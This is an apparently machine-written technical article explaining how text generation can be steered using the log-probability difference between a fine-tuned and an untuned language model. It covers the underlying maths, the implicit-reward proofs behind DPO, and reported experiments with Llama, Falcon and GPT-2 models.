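# Steering text generation with the log-probability difference between a tuned and an untuned model

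## How two models' probabilities are combined at each token

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually train one on a very large body of text first, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, and anyone who has both versions can compare them word by word. Since about 2021, researchers have used such comparisons to steer text generation without further training the steered model. For each possible next word, they subtract the logarithm of the untuned model's probability from the logarithm of the tuned model's. The difference can then guide the model that produces the text, which may be the tuned model itself or a third, much larger one. The appeal is mostly practical, since tuning a very large model takes a great deal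 of computing power, and outsiders cannot do it at all when the developer keeps the weights (the network's internal numbers) private.

### Tokens, logits and the choice of the next word

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

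Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the one with the highest total probability. Both tend to loop in open-ended writing, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traced repetition and generic wording to maximising likelihood. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it occasionally picks one of the thousands of very improbable tokens. Most systems therefore narrow the set of candidates before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, so the set grows when the distribution is flat and shrinks when it is sharp (Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Beyond Tokens*, 2026).

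### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Language models are usually trained in three phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of unlabelled text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on selected examples, such as questions with good answers, and teaches the model to follow instructions. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network whose scores agree with those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and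 its multiplier, β, is called the KL strength.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped the separate reward model and trained directly on the comparisons. For each of the two answers, their method, DPO, computes the logarithm of the model's probability divided by that of a frozen reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. This gives d₁ for the preferred answer and d₂ for the rejected one. Training minimises −log σ(β(d₁ − d₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This makes the preferred answer gain on the rejected one relative to the reference, and pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count for more in each update. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to ordinary supervised learning. After running DPO, a developer has two models, one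 from before training and one from after, and the training has acted directly on the difference between their log-probabilities.

Here, "untuned" means the model before the training phase whose effect is being isolated. If that phase is DPO, for example, a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning counts as untuned.

### The log-probability difference

Write T(v) and U(v) for the probabilities that the tuned and the untuned model give to a token v after the same text. The log-probability difference is

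log T(v) − log U(v), or equally log [T(v) / U(v)].

The log-probability difference is positive where fine-tuning made the token more probable, negative where it made the token less probable, and zero where it left the probability unchanged. The difference for a longer passage is the sum of the differences for its tokens.

The log-probability difference for a token depends on its context, so the program has to run both models again after each new token. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why context matters with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". It compares two small models, one tuned on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. After this prompt, the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his", and steering away from that model makes "her" less probable. The word "her" is innocuous in most other sentences, so a fixed list of penalised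 words could not distinguish these cases.

To steer a model whose own probability for the token is S(v), one multiplies the difference by a guidance weight α and adds it:

log S(v) + α [log T(v) − log U(v)].

Softmax then turns the sums back into probabilities. Equivalently, the probability of each token v is S(v) × [T(v) / U(v)]^α, divided by the sum of this product over all tokens.

| Token | Steered model | Tuned model | Untuned model | Ratio T/U | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
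|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.2 |

At weight 1, the products are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.2. They add up to 0.9, and dividing each by that total gives the column of results. At weight 2, the ratios are squared to give 0.25, 2.25 and 1, and the products add up to exactly 1. Fine-tuning did not change token C's probability, but its combined probability rises slightly at weight 1 because the three results must add up to 1. Greedy decoding switches from A to B once the weight passes roughly 0.465, while under sampling the change is gradual.

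A higher weight can make answers more truthful but less informative. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested weights from 0.2 to 2.0 with Meta's Llama 2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of true answers rose steadily with the weight, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. The researchers suggest this may be because strong steering also makes the model more likely to decline to answer. Their main experiments use a weight of 1.

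Some papers write the formula with logits and others with log-probabilities. The two are interchangeable for steering a single token. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token at a given position. A difference of logits therefore differs from a difference of log-probabilities by a constant shared by the whole vocabulary. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The constants at each step differ between passages, however, so a program that compares sums over whole passages has to use log-probabilities.

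Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use the log-probability form, which they call emulated fine-tuning, and call the difference a "behavior delta". They illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives the wrong place, while its untuned version spreads probability over two cities and a year of birth. The ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities favours places over dates but carries little information about which place is correct. A large pretrained model has that information, but on its own it would be as likely to continue with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

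### Adding, scoring and maximising

Emulated fine-tuning and the proxy-tuning of Liu, Han and colleagues use the same formula, which adds the log-probability difference to the steered model's log-probabilities before the program chooses a token. The program needs access to the steered model's probabilities, ideally for the whole vocabulary. All the models must share one vocabulary so that each difference is added to the log-probability of the same token.

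A program can also leave the steered model's probabilities alone and use the difference only to score text that the model has already produced. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several short continuations from a large model, adds up the difference over each with a small tuned and untuned pair, keeps the one with the highest total and continues from there. Because the pair scores finished text, the program can re-tokenize that text for the small models, so their vocabulary may differ from the large model's. The large model also doesn't need to return probabilities. But scoring can only select among the continuations sampled. In the three-token example, B has the highest score but appears in only 51% of cases when the program draws twice from the steered model, and in 76% when it draws four times.

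The last method ignores the size of S(v) and picks the token with the largest difference, which in the example is always B. Adding with a large enough guidance weight gives the same result, because the difference then outweighs every other term. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) generates text this way from a DPO model and the same model before DPO, without a third model.

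Choosing tokens by the log-probability difference alone fails badly, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, give an example from a sentence about Barack Obama's birth, in which a large model assigns the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and a small one assigns it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The log difference of 10.6 is the highest in the vocabulary, well above that of the correct continuation, "1961". The method also scores easy tokens too low. After "unic", both models give about 0.99 to the fragment that completes "unicorn", so the difference is close to zero and almost any odd token would score higher.

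Their remedy is a plausibility threshold, τ, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least τ times that of the most probable token. They set τ to 0.1, so a token with probability 0.99 excludes all others, which share the remaining 0.01, and the model completes the word "unicorn". Berdoz and colleagues apply the same filter to the tuned model's probabilities. (Both papers write α for this threshold, and Li and colleagues use τ for a temperature that sharpens or flattens the small model's distribution.) DExperts similarly discards the steered model's improbable tokens before adding the small models' contribution, so that the pair cannot bring those tokens back.

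### Toxic against harmless, large against small

Neither of the two papers from which the current methods descend contrasted a model with its own untuned version in its main experiments. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models in opposite directions, an "expert" on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. They added twice the difference between the two models' log-probabilities to those of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They then generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored their toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation fell from 0.527 to 0.314, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation among the 25 fell from 0.520 to 0.128. For GPT-3 Ada, where they could see only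 the 100 most probable tokens at each step, the average score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.525 to 0.293.

Small experts worked as well as large ones, which later made the method interesting for big models. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a larger model, rose from about 25 to 32, indicating some loss of fluency, but human raters found the outputs equally fluent. The raters judged the steered text less toxic only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This gap is much smaller than the classifier's scores would suggest, and Liu and colleagues warn that such classifiers are far from accurate.

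Contrastive decoding uses no tuned model. Li and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities of a small pretrained model from those of a large one in the same family, for instance OPT-125M from OPT-13B (Meta models with 125 million and 13 billion parameters). They then searched for the text with the largest difference, subject to the threshold. They reasoned that small models are more prone to repetition and drift than large ones, so subtraction would remove these faults. Human raters chose the resulting text over text from nucleus sampling as more coherent 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and as more fluent 1.4 times as often, although they leaned towards nucleus sampling for fluency on stories generated with GPT-2 XL. Without the threshold, the GPT-2 score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale up to 1, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01.

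Subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's isolates the effect of additional capacity in pretraining, while subtracting an untuned model's from those of a tuned model of the same size isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Only the tuning difference has a direction that a developer chose. The size difference also depends on the small model having faults worth subtracting. When Li and colleagues subtracted a small model already tuned for summarisation, the summaries were worse than with no subtraction, because the small model's most probable outputs were good.

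The two contrasts are nonetheless equivalent at a guidance weight of 1. Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on proxy-tuning that the terms of the sum can then be regrouped: large + (small tuned − small untuned) = small tuned + (large − small untuned). In the example, multiplying the tuned model's 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 by the steered-to-untuned ratios of 1.25, 0.75 and 1 gives the same products as before, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.2. One can therefore describe the result as a large model with a small model's tuning added, or as a small tuned model with a large model's pretraining added. The terms can't be regrouped this way at other weights.

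Later work applied the subtraction to tasks other than reducing toxicity and writing stories. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that it raised LLaMA-65B's scores above GPT-3.5's on a commonsense test and a school mathematics test, though newer models have since surpassed both. *RAST* (2025) returned to contrasting tuned and untuned models, using models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and their own base versions. Wang and colleagues now define contrastive decoding broadly enough to include both DExperts and Li's method.

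The formula can also be used to remove knowledge. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies it to models that are asked to forecast from a past date but already have information about what happened afterwards. The method trains two small models on different samples of text and adds the weighted difference of their logits to the large model's logits. It performs well even when the small models are trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Li and colleagues, however, had found that using a trigram model as the small model made their generated text worse. A plausible explanation is that two trigram models make much the same errors, which cancel in the subtraction, whereas when a trigram model is paired with a large network, all of the trigram model's errors remain in the difference.

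## The proof that a tuned and an untuned model define a reward

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to earn as much reward as possible, with a penalty for departing from the untuned model. For the best possible tuned model, the log-probability difference between the two models is proportional to the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. One can therefore recover the reward from the two models, up to that constant.

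### The best model under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, and let U(y) be the probability that the untuned model gives to a complete answer y. Let r(y) be the reward for that answer, a number that is higher for better answers. The developer wants the model P that maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log [P(y) / U(y)],

where both averages run over answers sampled from P. The second average is the KL divergence of P from the untuned model, and β is the KL strength. The solution multiplies each answer's untuned probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

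T(y) = U(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of U(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so it depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [T(y) / U(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this expression for r(y) in the objective shows that no other model does better. The terms in U cancel, leaving β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from T. β log Z is the same for every P, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. The maximum is therefore at P = T, where the objective equals β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof and points out that it also justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating probability distributions.

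In a small example, the language has two tokens, a and b, and every answer is two tokens long. The untuned model is uniform, so each of the four answers has probability 0.25. β is 1, and the reward r is ln 3, or 1.099, for aa and zero for ab, ba and bb, so exp(r) is 3 for aa and 1 for the rest. Z is then 0.25 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. The tuned model gives aa a probability of 0.5 and each other answer one sixth. Its average reward is 0.549 and its KL divergence from the untuned model is 0.144, so the objective is 0.405, which is ln 1.5. The untuned model would score 0.275. A model that always wrote aa would have an average reward of 1.099 but a KL penalty of 1.386, so it would score −0.288.

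Without the penalty, always writing aa would be optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly, because maximising r alone would put all the probability on the single best text.

DPO depends on the rearranged equation. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Z is a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. But both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. The probability becomes σ(β(d₁ − d₂)), the expression in DPO's training objective, which predicts human choices from the two models' probabilities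 alone. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this closed-form link between reward and model as the method's key idea. In the example, the difference is 0.693 for aa and −0.405 for ab. The gap of 1.099 equals the gap between their rewards, so the predicted probability that a person prefers aa is σ(1.099), or 0.75.

### The reward for a single token

So far, the reward scores a complete answer. Steering needs a score for each token, which a reward given only at the end does not obviously supply. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that the log-probability difference for a single token also has an exact meaning, which they express using two ideas from reinforcement learning, value and advantage.

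The value V of an unfinished text is the best result that the penalised objective allows from that point on. It equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the untuned model's continuations. For the bare prompt this is β log Z, and for a finished answer it is simply the reward. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it. The theorem then reads

β × [log T(v) − log U(v)] = V(text followed by v) − V(text).

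The first step of the proof is to find the probability that the tuned model begins with a given passage. This is the sum of its probabilities for all answers with that beginning, and by the formula for T it equals the untuned model's probability for the passage, times exp(V/β), divided by Z. The second step is to divide the result for the passage with v appended by the result for the passage alone. Z cancels, and the quotient, which is the tuned model's probability for v, equals U(v) times exp(ΔV/β), where ΔV is the change in value. If the reward also includes terms for individual tokens along the way, the term for v also appears on the right-hand side. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), a paper on training models to predict sequences, had already linked a reward-based distribution over whole sequences to token-level values, using induction backwards from the last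 token.

| Choice | Untuned | Tuned | Value before | Value after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a as first token | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| b as first token | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |
| a after a | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| b after a | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| a or b after b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first a scores 0.288, even though the reward is given only when the answer is complete, because only texts that begin with a can become aa. After an initial b, the next token doesn't affect the reward, so both tokens score zero. When the program adds up the differences along a text, the intermediate values cancel, so the running sum is always the value of the text so far minus the value of the prompt. For aa, the sum is 0.288 + 0.405 = 0.693, which is ln 3 − ln 1.5.

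This is why Zhou and colleagues could rank half-written continuations by their summed difference. The sum already includes an estimate of the reward still to come, whereas in most search problems the reward collected so far predicts the final total poorly. They describe the value as the expected final reward, but it is slightly lower, because it also subtracts a penalty for departing from the untuned model. After the first "a" in the example, the tuned model's expected reward is 0.824 and the value is 0.693.

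Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the token-level reading with a Reddit post about a salary negotiation. In an accurate summary of the post, they changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management, then coloured each token by its implicit reward under a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. The two false details stood out and the other tokens kept similar scores, even though the training data compared only whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative observation.

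The equation also distinguishes two similar searches. Since log T(y) equals log U(y) + r(y)/β minus a constant, a beam search for the tuned model's most probable answer maximises the reward plus β times the untuned log-probability, whereas a search for the largest difference maximises the reward alone and therefore needs the plausibility threshold. Rafailov and colleagues tried the first search on DPO models for summarisation. Keeping five candidate texts in parallel raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, but with more candidates the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. A penalty in the objective evidently does not prevent a thorough search from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

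### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for T as Bayes' rule. The untuned model is the prior, a distribution over texts before any evidence about quality. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. Their proof treats exp(r) as the probability that a text is acceptable, which requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting ln 3 from every reward in the example meets this condition and leaves the tuned model unchanged. The answer aa is then always acceptable, and each of the others is acceptable with probability 1/3. Sampling from the untuned model and discarding unacceptable answers would keep half of all samples, and half of those kept would be aa, as in the tuned model.

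The strength of the KL penalty, β, sets how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a weak penalty as equivalent to treating the evidence almost as absolute truth, and a strong one as equivalent to making only a modest update. In the example, the tuned probability of aa is 0.75 when β is 0.5 and 0.37 when β is 2, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

If β is 1 and r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then the value V of a half-written text is the logarithm of the probability that it will turn out inoffensive when the untuned model finishes it. A token's difference is the logarithm of the factor by which the token changes that probability. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) describes FUDGE, a 2021 method that trains a classifier to estimate this kind of probability for each possible next token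 and adds its logarithm to the language model's log-probability. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities from the tuned model's gives the same quantity without training a classifier.

Korbak and colleagues think the Bayesian account explains more than the reinforcement-learning one. Maximising reward without the KL term ruins a model, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence but does not fit the reinforcement-learning framework, gets comparable results. The Bayesian account also treats fine-tuning and steering as two ways of approximating the same posterior. Fine-tuning searches for network weights that come close to it, while steering draws samples that resemble it. A developer can therefore choose the wrong target or approximate the right one badly, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. Korbak and colleagues concede that the theory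 does not yet explain why the reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing training settings.

### Why the reward need not be what people prefer

The identity holds for every pair of models, so it cannot show that subtracting an untuned model from a tuned one reveals what people value. For any T and U, provided U gives some probability to every text that T can produce, we can define r(y) as β log [T(y)/U(y)]. Then U(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is T(y), the sum Z is 1, and T is the optimal model for this reward. Mitchell and colleagues use this generality to apply emulated fine-tuning to models that nobody trained on a reward, such as Vicuna, which its developers fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The identity would also hold for a model tuned on insults, or for one whose weights someone had changed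 at random. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about single tokens, showing that a language model's logits are always optimal for some reward, which may not be smooth or well behaved.

Any connection to preferences therefore has to come from the training data. DPO provides one by fitting the log-probability differences to people's choices, but the connection holds only as far as the Bradley–Terry model describes those choices and the comparisons cover the texts in question. How well the fitted reward predicts preferences on new text has to be measured.

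Even when a developer did train on an explicit reward, the pair gives that reward only if training reached the optimum, which it often doesn't. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A model stopped before the optimum has its own implicit reward, which may resemble the developer's without matching it. The two models don't determine β either. Mitchell and colleagues set it to 1 because the identity holds for any value, so the pair gives the reward only up to a scale factor.

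The constant β log Z causes a different ambiguity. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices between answers and have the same optimal model, so comparing the two models cannot distinguish them. For example, adding five points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave the tuned model unchanged. They prove that every reward is equivalent to one of the form β log [T/U]. In the example, this version is 0.693 for aa and −0.405 for the other answers, all 0.405 below the original reward. A program can therefore use the log-probability difference to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to compare answers to different prompts.

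A difference of zero has no special meaning. Rafailov and colleagues show that the difference, averaged over text from the untuned model, is negative whenever tuning has changed the model's probabilities, because the average equals minus the KL divergence of the untuned model from the tuned one. In the example it is −0.131. This helps explain why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled people who use the method. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so these answers are typical output of the untuned model, and their average difference has to drop below zero. The probability of the rejected answers falls further, so the gap still widens.

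The ambiguity is larger for single tokens. Suppose we assign zero to every finished text and any number to every unfinished one. If we add to each token's reward the number for the text after that token and subtract the number for the text before it, the total reward for a complete answer changes only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The optimal model stays the same, a result that Rafailov and colleagues take from 1999 work on reinforcement learning. The 0.288 for the first "a" is thus one of many token-level rewards that fit the same two models. It is the convenient one for steering, but it does not show that a reader would have been pleased at that point.

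### Using a small pair's reward with a larger model

A small tuned and untuned pair can supply the reward while a large model S writes the text because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the untuned model that defines the reward and the model that anchors the penalty can be different. The optimal answer distribution is then S(y) × [T(y)/U(y)], divided by the sum of this product over all answers. The normaliser Z was 1 when the pair was used on its own, but Mitchell and colleagues note that a normaliser reappears here because S and U no longer cancel.

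With a guidance weight of α, the target is S(y) × [T(y)/U(y)]^α. Comparing this with the formula for T shows that the target is the optimum for the pair's reward at a KL strength of β/α, so doubling the guidance weight is equivalent to halving the KL strength.

The proof does not guarantee that the small pair's reward is suitable for the large model. Rafailov and colleagues say that one reason for the KL penalty is to keep the tuned model near the kind of text on which its reward is accurate. In emulated fine-tuning, the penalty instead keeps the output near the large model. If the large model writes text unlike anything in the small pair's training data, such as a correct proof that neither small model can follow, the derivation does not ensure that the pair's score for it is informative. There is also no theorem that tuning the large model on the same data would have produced the same implicit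 reward, so experiments have to show how often the two rewards are close.

### When a score for unfinished text is well defined

Many methods steer generation one token at a time with an ordinary reward model instead, one trained only on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give any score to an unfinished text. Its training compares only final scores, so any intermediate scores satisfy the training objective equally well. In their extreme case, the model scores every unfinished text at zero and gives the whole reward to the last token, so steering with it could affect only the choice of that token.

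Their remedy is to train the reward model on beginnings of answers as well, assuming that the beginning of the preferred answer is better than the beginning of the rejected one. This assumption can fail, since two answers may begin identically, but with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between the scores of two beginnings still gives the probability that an answer continuing the first is preferred to an answer continuing the second. In their summarisation tests, an independent reward model gave outputs steered this way an average score of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for steering with a reward model trained on complete texts. On dialogue, the average rose from −0.97 to −0.88, a difference well within the standard errors.

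A tuned and untuned pair avoids the problem because the scores of complete texts determine the scores of their beginnings, so the scores of unfinished texts can't simply all be set to zero. A language model's probability for a beginning is the sum of its probabilities for all the ways of finishing it. The ratio of tuned to untuned probability for a beginning therefore equals the average ratio for complete answers, taken over the untuned model's continuations. In the example, that ratio is 2 for aa and two thirds for ab. The average is four thirds, and its logarithm is 0.288, the score of the first a.

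A well-defined score can still be poor, because it averages over all continuations, including the vast majority that no person ever compared. On those continuations, DPO constrains the models only through what the network generalises from its training data.

Definitions of value also differ in what they assume about the rest of the text. Rashid treats generation as a decision process with a reward only at the end, and sets the value of an unfinished text to the highest value that one more token can reach. Under this rule, the prompt and the first a in the example would both have a value of 1.099, since either can still lead to aa. The value in the log-probability difference instead averages over the untuned model's continuations, giving extra weight to those with higher reward. It approaches the maximum only as β goes to zero. The average is a better fit for a program that samples its text,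 since sampling will not always choose the best continuation.

### The error from normalising at each token

Even with a perfect reward, emulated fine-tuning does not sample from the optimal distribution over complete answers. It rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas the optimal distribution multiplies each complete answer's probability by its ratio and rescales once over all answers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is an approximation, used because the sum over complete answers is intractable.

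With the same small pair, suppose the steered model gives *a* a probability of 0.5 as the first token, 0.9 after a first *a*, and 0.5 after a first *b*. Its probabilities for *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are then 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying these by the values of exp(r), which are 3, 1, 1 and 1, gives 1.35, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1.9. The exact target therefore begins with *a* with probability 1.4/1.9, or 0.737. The token-level rule multiplies the first-token probability of 0.5 by 4/3 for *a* and by 2/3 for *b*, so it begins with *a* with probability 0.667. After a first *a*, both methods give a second *a* a probability of 0.964. The token-level rule therefore gives the complete answer *aa* a probability of 0.643 instead of 0.711, and the whole error comes from the first token.

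The mistake comes from the small pair. Its difference for the first a reflects how often the small untuned model would follow it with another a, which is half the time. The steered model would do so nine times in ten, so the first a should get a higher score than the pair gives it. If the steered model did so only one time in ten, the exact probability of starting with a would be 0.545, and the token-level rule's 0.667 would be too high. In general, the rule undervalues openings from which the steered model is more likely than the small untuned model to reach a good ending, and overvalues openings from which it is less likely.

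At a guidance weight of 1, the error disappears if the steered model is the pair's own untuned model, because adding the difference restores the tuned model. At other weights, the error returns even without a third model. For example, when the uniform model is steered with a weight of 2, the exact target begins with "a" in 83.3% of cases and the token-level rule in 80%.

Removing the error would require summing over every way of finishing the text, for each candidate token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 texts of 100 tokens. Rashid and colleagues mention twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which approximates these sums with learned functions, but they prefer to accept the error. They prove that, with a reward model trained on the beginnings of texts, the token-level rule is a ratio of two optimal distributions, one for texts that stop at the current token and one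 for texts that stop just before it. The figure of 0.667 fits this description because it is the exact optimum for one-token answers, with the small pair's value as their reward. They argue that no single length is more correct than the others. That is a reasonable defence of a practical rule, but a developer who wants to imitate a directly tuned large model does have a specific target, the distribution over complete answers.

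## Experiments that add a small model's tuning to a larger model

To test whether a small pair's reward suits a larger model, experiments usually add the log-probability difference between the small tuned and untuned models to a large untuned model. They then compare the result with the same large model after direct tuning. The share of the gap closed is the steered model's gain over the untuned large model, divided by the directly tuned model's gain. If the untuned model scores 40, the tuned one 60 and the steered one 55, steering has closed 75% of the gap.

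This percentage can overstate the benefit of steering, because the small tuned model may score nearly as well on its own. If it scored 54 in this example, it would close 70% of the gap without any large model, and steering would have added only one point. The small tuned model's score is therefore as important a baseline as the untuned large model's. Mitchell and colleagues use the small tuned model's score as the zero point of their scale, whereas Liu and colleagues' work on proxy-tuning uses the untuned large model's, so their percentages are not comparable.

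Both scales are also based on average scores. A steered model can match a tuned model's accuracy while answering different questions correctly, so a high percentage does not show that the two models behave alike.

### Which abilities come from which phase of training

Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning to study what a model gains from larger-scale pretraining and what it gains from larger-scale tuning. They tested Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters (7B and 70B), Falcon at 7B and 180B, and Llama 1 at 7B and 65B, with Vicuna as the tuned version of Llama 1. The largest Vicuna was only 33B, so for Llama 1 the "directly tuned" model was about half the size of the steered one.

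The prompts were 256 everyday requests from dialogues published by the AI company Anthropic and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded each answer by counting its factual errors and, as a measure of helpfulness, estimating the probability that a critical user would be satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowd workers and attributed nearly 80% of the disagreements to mistakes by the workers.

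The experiments covered two combinations. One adds the small pair's log-probability difference (tuned minus untuned) to the large untuned model's log-probabilities, and the other adds the large pair's difference to the small untuned model's. Scores are scaled so that the small tuned model gets 0 and the large tuned model gets 1.

| Combination | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model + small pair | 0.67 | 0.30 |
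| Small untuned model + large pair | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger-scale pretraining mainly improves factual accuracy and larger-scale tuning mainly improves helpfulness. The setup in the first row is the useful one for someone who wants to avoid tuning a large model. It gives nearly 70% of the improvement in factuality but less than a third of the improvement in helpfulness. All six combinations of model family and dataset show the same pattern, with factuality between 0.43 and 1.04 and helpfulness between 0.09 and 0.40.

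The second row is less reliable. Falcon's factuality scores there were −2.39 and −1.53, far below the small tuned model's. The six individual results average −0.35, and reach 0.31 only if those two count as zero. Mitchell and colleagues ran the 180B Falcon models at reduced numerical precision for this test and expected some effect on quality. Short answers also tend to score better when errors are counted per answer, because they give a model fewer chances to be wrong.

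Neither row includes the large untuned model on its own. The group did test it alone on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic checks, where it accounts for most of the improvement.

| Llama 2 system | Share solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B tuned | 0.128 | 21 |
| 70B untuned | 0.207 | 34 |
| 70B steered | 0.220 | 36 |
| 70B steered, size difference × 1.2 | 0.244 | 40 |
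| 70B steered, size difference × 1.5 | 0.256 | 42 |
| 70B tuned | 0.280 | 46 |

With the standard formula, steering solved two more problems than the untuned 70B model, which could easily be chance. For the two higher scores, Mitchell and colleagues regrouped the formula as small tuned + (large − small untuned) and multiplied the difference in brackets by 1.2 and 1.5. This multiplier amplifies the effect of additional pretraining but not the effect of tuning, so it is different from the guidance weight. They report that steering with the multiplier of 1.5 closes 84% of the gap, measured from the 7B tuned model. Measured from the untuned 70B model, steering closed 17% with the standard formula and 67% with the multiplier of 1.5. On ELI5, amplification reduced factual errors but also made the answers less helpful, though still more helpful than the small tuned model's.

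*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) applies the same size difference during the small model's training, with a weight of 0.8. It warns that with a much larger weight, the small model can learn the large model's errors and the training examples can have too little influence.

Mitchell and colleagues used no plausibility threshold in their main tests. When they applied the size difference only to tokens within the small tuned model's most probable 95%, errors per answer fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter cut-offs raised them to about 0.35. Adding the difference is evidently much less fragile than choosing tokens by the difference alone, presumably because a token also needs a reasonable probability under the other models in the sum.

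### Mixing two kinds of tuning

Some goals of tuning conflict. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars, where a more helpful answer would be more harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance between such goals during training, but a developer using log-probability differences can set it when the model runs.

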